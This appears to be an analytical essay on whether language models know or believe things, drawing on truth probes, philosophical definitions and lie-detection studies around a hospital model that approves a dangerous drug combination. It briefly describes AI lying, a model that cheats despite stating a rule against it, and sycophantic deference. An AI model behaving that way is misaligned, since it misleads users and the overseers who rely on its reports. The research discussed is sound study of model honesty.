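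Truth probes can fail in many ways besides mishandling negation. Researchers can only train and test them on statements whose truth is settled, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and socially acceptable. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for any of these properties could score nearly as well as a probe for truth. Adding negated sentences to the training data does not solve this problem.

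Probes still transfer poorly between sets of questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent probes from relying on features such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so length alone could not help. After training on one set of trivia questions, the probes had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, in three small models. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models have a general signal of correctness. If so, either the signal is weak or their probes detect it poorly, and the results would not meet a demanding standard of uniformity in either case.

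### Two definitions of knowledge

Knowledge is usually thought to require more than belief. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions into conditions that researchers could test on a language model. One of them, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, treats knowledge as true belief but sets a high standard for belief. On this definition, a model knows a statement if:

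- the statement is true;
- the model has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives;
- the model also believes everything that follows logically from it; and
- the model believes nothing that implies it is false.

Another definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from Robert Nozick, requires justification but less consistency. A model knows a statement if:

- the statement is true;
- the model has high confidence in it; and
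- the belief has a justification, such as sound reasoning from the model or a source in its training data.

They tried both definitions on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals under the first definition, but it did under the second, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals despite laying eggs.

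The first definition is too strict for ordinary use. Many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't know about platypuses. They probably mean that mammals generally don't, which doesn't contradict the fact that platypuses do. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, either. For example, a mathematician can accept a set of axioms without believing every theorem that follows from them.

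It also comes close to ruling out knowledge without action. If approving the prescription amounts to saying that the drugs are safe together, the hospital's model contradicted its own statement about bleeding, so by this definition it never knew about the danger. Under the second definition, the model could have known if its explanation of the bleeding is a real justification and not just a plausible story. This can be hard to establish, as the research on written reasoning shows.

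A third definition requires a belief to usually lead to correct predictions on relevant matters, and the platypus belief meets it. Another requires the belief to result from aiming at truth, and the last treats knowledge as impossible to break down into simpler parts. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models currently know things. Among the philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while the computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no.

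### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds a dispositional view of belief, on which believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel roughly as a believer would. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will tend to take another route, warn other drivers and be surprised to see cars crossing it. A dispositional view doesn't require any particular representation in a person's head or a model's hidden states.

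People sometimes have only part of such a pattern. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to students show that she assumes otherwise. He thinks she is somewhere between believing and not believing in equal intelligence, so it would be wrong to say simply that she does or doesn't. On his view, once we have described what she does in which circumstances, there is no further fact to discover about whether she believes it.

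On this view, the engineer's results already settle the question. The model answers correctly about warfarin and aspirin when asked but does the wrong thing when it checks prescriptions, so it neither clearly believes nor clearly fails to believe that the combination is dangerous. A hidden state that clearly encoded the danger would change this only if it also affected what the model was disposed to do.

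Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look inside models because a model's text provides much less evidence of belief than a person's behaviour does, and because hidden states are far easier to inspect than brains. This argument is weaker for agents that use tools and work through long tasks, because researchers can check whether the agents' many actions fit a given belief.

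Schwitzgebel's view doesn't require a yes or no answer in a mixed case. But it describes the split pattern without explaining it, and people who want to assign blame or repair the model need that explanation.

### Do the norms of belief apply to models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a language model is more like a person, whom we criticise for believing contradictions, or a library, which we don't criticise for containing books that disagree. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not.

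Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Its internal states do their job if they help predict the next token, even when the text is false, so it makes no sense to criticise the model as irrational. But developers usually train models further, and human raters reward truthful answers. Truth may then become part of what the internal states are for, in which case they can be beliefs and the model ought to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they think is true, and leave open how close the connection to truth has to be for the states to count as beliefs.

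They also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a statement:

strength of belief = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Here P(assent) is the probability that the model answers "yes", or something equivalent, when asked whether the statement is true. P(dissent) is the corresponding probability of "no". If the hospital's model has a 30% chance of saying the drugs are safe together, a 50% chance of saying they are not and a 20% chance of avoiding the question, its belief that they are safe has a strength of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%. To be coherent, its belief that they are not safe should have a strength of 62.5%.

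The argument for coherence is that incoherent beliefs are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the drugs are safe and 60% confident that they are not. One statement is true and the other false, so the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With 50% for each, they would add up to 0.50, whichever statement is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any beliefs that break the rules of probability can be improved in this way.

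The formula's result depends heavily on how a model tends to answer. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logical argument, largely because of a misplaced threshold, so the formula would count it as believing both a conclusion and its opposite. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the formula to "revealed belief", because it would count a lie as a belief. It could support the claim that a model knew about the bleeding risk and approved the prescription, but not the claim that a model knew the answer to the question used for the measurement and answered it falsely.

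### Too strict or too lenient

The table applies these standards to the engineer's results. It leaves out the requirement that the statement be true, which all the standards for knowledge share and this case meets.

| Standard | Did the model know about the danger? |
|---|---|
| The danger is decodable | Yes |
| Harding's criteria | It represented the danger for answering the question, but not for approving |
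| Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements | To some degree, depending on further tests |
| True belief with all its consequences | No, if approving amounts to saying that the drugs are safe |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if its explanation is sound |
| Dispositional belief | Partly |
| Belief that aims at truth | It believed in the danger, if its training made truth the aim |
| The danger determined the verdict | No |

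Under the strictest standard, in the last row, a model knows only what determines the behaviour in question. If the danger had determined the verdict, the model would have rejected the prescription. It approved the prescription, so by this standard it did not know about the danger. The same reasoning applies to every failure of every model, so knowing without acting is impossible by definition. Experiments then cannot test whether a model knew what it failed to act on, and "the model didn't know" means only that it made a mistake.

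A milder version requires only that the information influence the behaviour. Under this version, a model that approved by a smaller margin because of the bleeding risk would have known about the risk, even though other influences outweighed it. This allows some cases of knowing without doing, but not the engineer's, because the margin there did not change.

The standard in the first row is too easy to meet. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing the world only means carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to language models doing so. But tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that the snow does not know which animals have passed.

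This standard would be far too generous for a language model. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the last hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt, so it carries information about everything that follows from the prompt. A model that reads a 300-digit number would count as knowing the number's prime factors, since the number determines them. Allowing only linear probes excludes such cases, but an untrained network would still count as knowing about faults in robot arms, because a linear probe could detect them from its hidden states.

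Levinstein and Herrmann give another reason not to equate what a probe decodes with what a model believes. They imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. This person can predict the market perfectly by reversing the uncle's forecasts. The predictions come entirely from the uncle's information, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes and acts on when he buys stocks.

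### Other behaviour of the same model

A natural compromise is that a model knows something if the information guides other things it does, even if it doesn't guide the behaviour in question. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) takes roughly this approach, defining a lie as a false statement by a model that "knows" the truth "in a demonstrable sense". By this standard, the hospital's model knew about the bleeding risk, because removing the information changed its answer to the question. A model that judges a request harmful but doesn't refuse it would also know that the request is harmful. Neither snow nor an untrained network would count as knowing. Information such as phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer would count as knowledge only if it guided something else BERT does.

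This still leaves open how much other behaviour is enough. A single correct answer to a yes-or-no question could be luck, or a habit of saying "no" to anything about drugs. Requiring the model to get every related question right would bring back the platypus problem. There is no obvious place to draw the line between these extremes, but suggesting a safer painkiller for a patient on warfarin, explaining why and asking about recent bleeding is plainly better evidence of knowledge than giving 100 correct answers to rewordings of the same question.

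Choosing the prompts is harder, because a prompt can supply the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. If the engineer adds 50 labelled prescriptions to the prompt and the model then identifies the dangerous ones, it may have learned the pattern from those examples, just as a probe would have. With enough such help, a capable model could demonstrate almost anything, and the compromise would become as generous as decodability. If researchers instead allow only prompts that closely resemble the original request, the model will probably fail them all in the same way, which makes the compromise nearly as strict as requiring the information to guide the approval itself.

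A prompt can also change whose beliefs the model expresses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. In character, a model said that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set, but as an ordinary assistant it said that the landing was real. Both statements come from the same weights, so "what the model believes" is ambiguous unless researchers specify the prompt.

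Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They count any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even in a role that the user requested. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false statement can mislead people whatever caused it. The definition is sensible for that purpose, but it is broader than the ordinary meaning of lying, since few people would call an actor a liar for reading a villain's lines.

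They then tested whether eight existing probes for truth and deception followed the default belief. Many failed when the model was in character. The researchers also ran tests that separated truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the prompt asked for a sum and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The right number appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detected obedience instead of truth would score the wrong answer as more truthful. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests, although a new probe from the same researchers passed all three. A probe that seems to show what a model knew may therefore have detected only that the model was following instructions or saying something likely.

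The same ambiguity arises in the hospital case. Suppose the model mentions the bleeding risk when the prompt says "You are a pharmacist" but not when it says "You check whether forms are complete". Information about the risk is then available to the model in the first role, but it is unclear whether we should say the model knew about the risk in the second. A default might settle how to use the word "knew", but the developer would still need to find out which role the model was in when it approved the prescription.

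### Forgetfulness and weakness of will

People also fail to act on what they know, and we don't usually conclude that they never knew it. You know your own address even while you are asleep. In the same sense, a correct answer in a separate conversation may be enough to say that the model knew the danger of combining warfarin and aspirin. But "it knew and approved them anyway" also suggests that the model recalled the danger while checking the prescription.

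Human failures can be of either kind. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly heads for it on his way to work. He knows about the closure but isn't thinking of it. A smoker who lights a cigarette while thinking that it would be better not to shows weakness of will. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that this is impossible because nobody knowingly chooses the worse option. Most people reject his position, which resembles the strictest standard for models, because weakness of will seems familiar from their own lives.

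A model that leaves the dungeon in NetHack but can explain in another conversation why this is fatal looks like the forgetful driver. One that writes down the rule against cheating and then cheats looks more like the smoker. These comparisons give us good reason to reject the strictest standard, since we would not apply it to people, but they are much less helpful for explaining what happened inside the model.

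We say that the driver forgot because he normally avoids closed roads, and habit or tiredness explains the exception. When he sees the barrier, he remembers the notice and turns around. If the hospital's model approves every dangerous combination that arrives on the same form, its approvals aren't lapses, because it doesn't normally reject such combinations on that form. The model is more like a student who can recite a rule in an exam but has never learned to apply it. When it answers the direct question, it also has no memory of approving the prescription, so it can't be recalling something it overlooked.

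Weakness of will requires a judgement about what would be best and a desire that overrides it. A smoker's craving can explain a failure to quit, rather than just name it, because the craving also has other effects, such as restlessness on a long flight. To describe a model this way, researchers would have to identify the competing influence and find its effects elsewhere. Training to agree with users is one candidate. If it explained why the model approved a dangerous prescription, the model should reject such prescriptions more often when the prompt says that the doctor has doubts about them, and it should also defer to doctors on matters unrelated to drugs.

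Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can return a model to exactly the same state as often as necessary, remove one piece of information and see whether it still acts the same way. Nobody can put the driver back at the junction in the same state of mind, minus one memory, to see whether he still turns towards the bridge.
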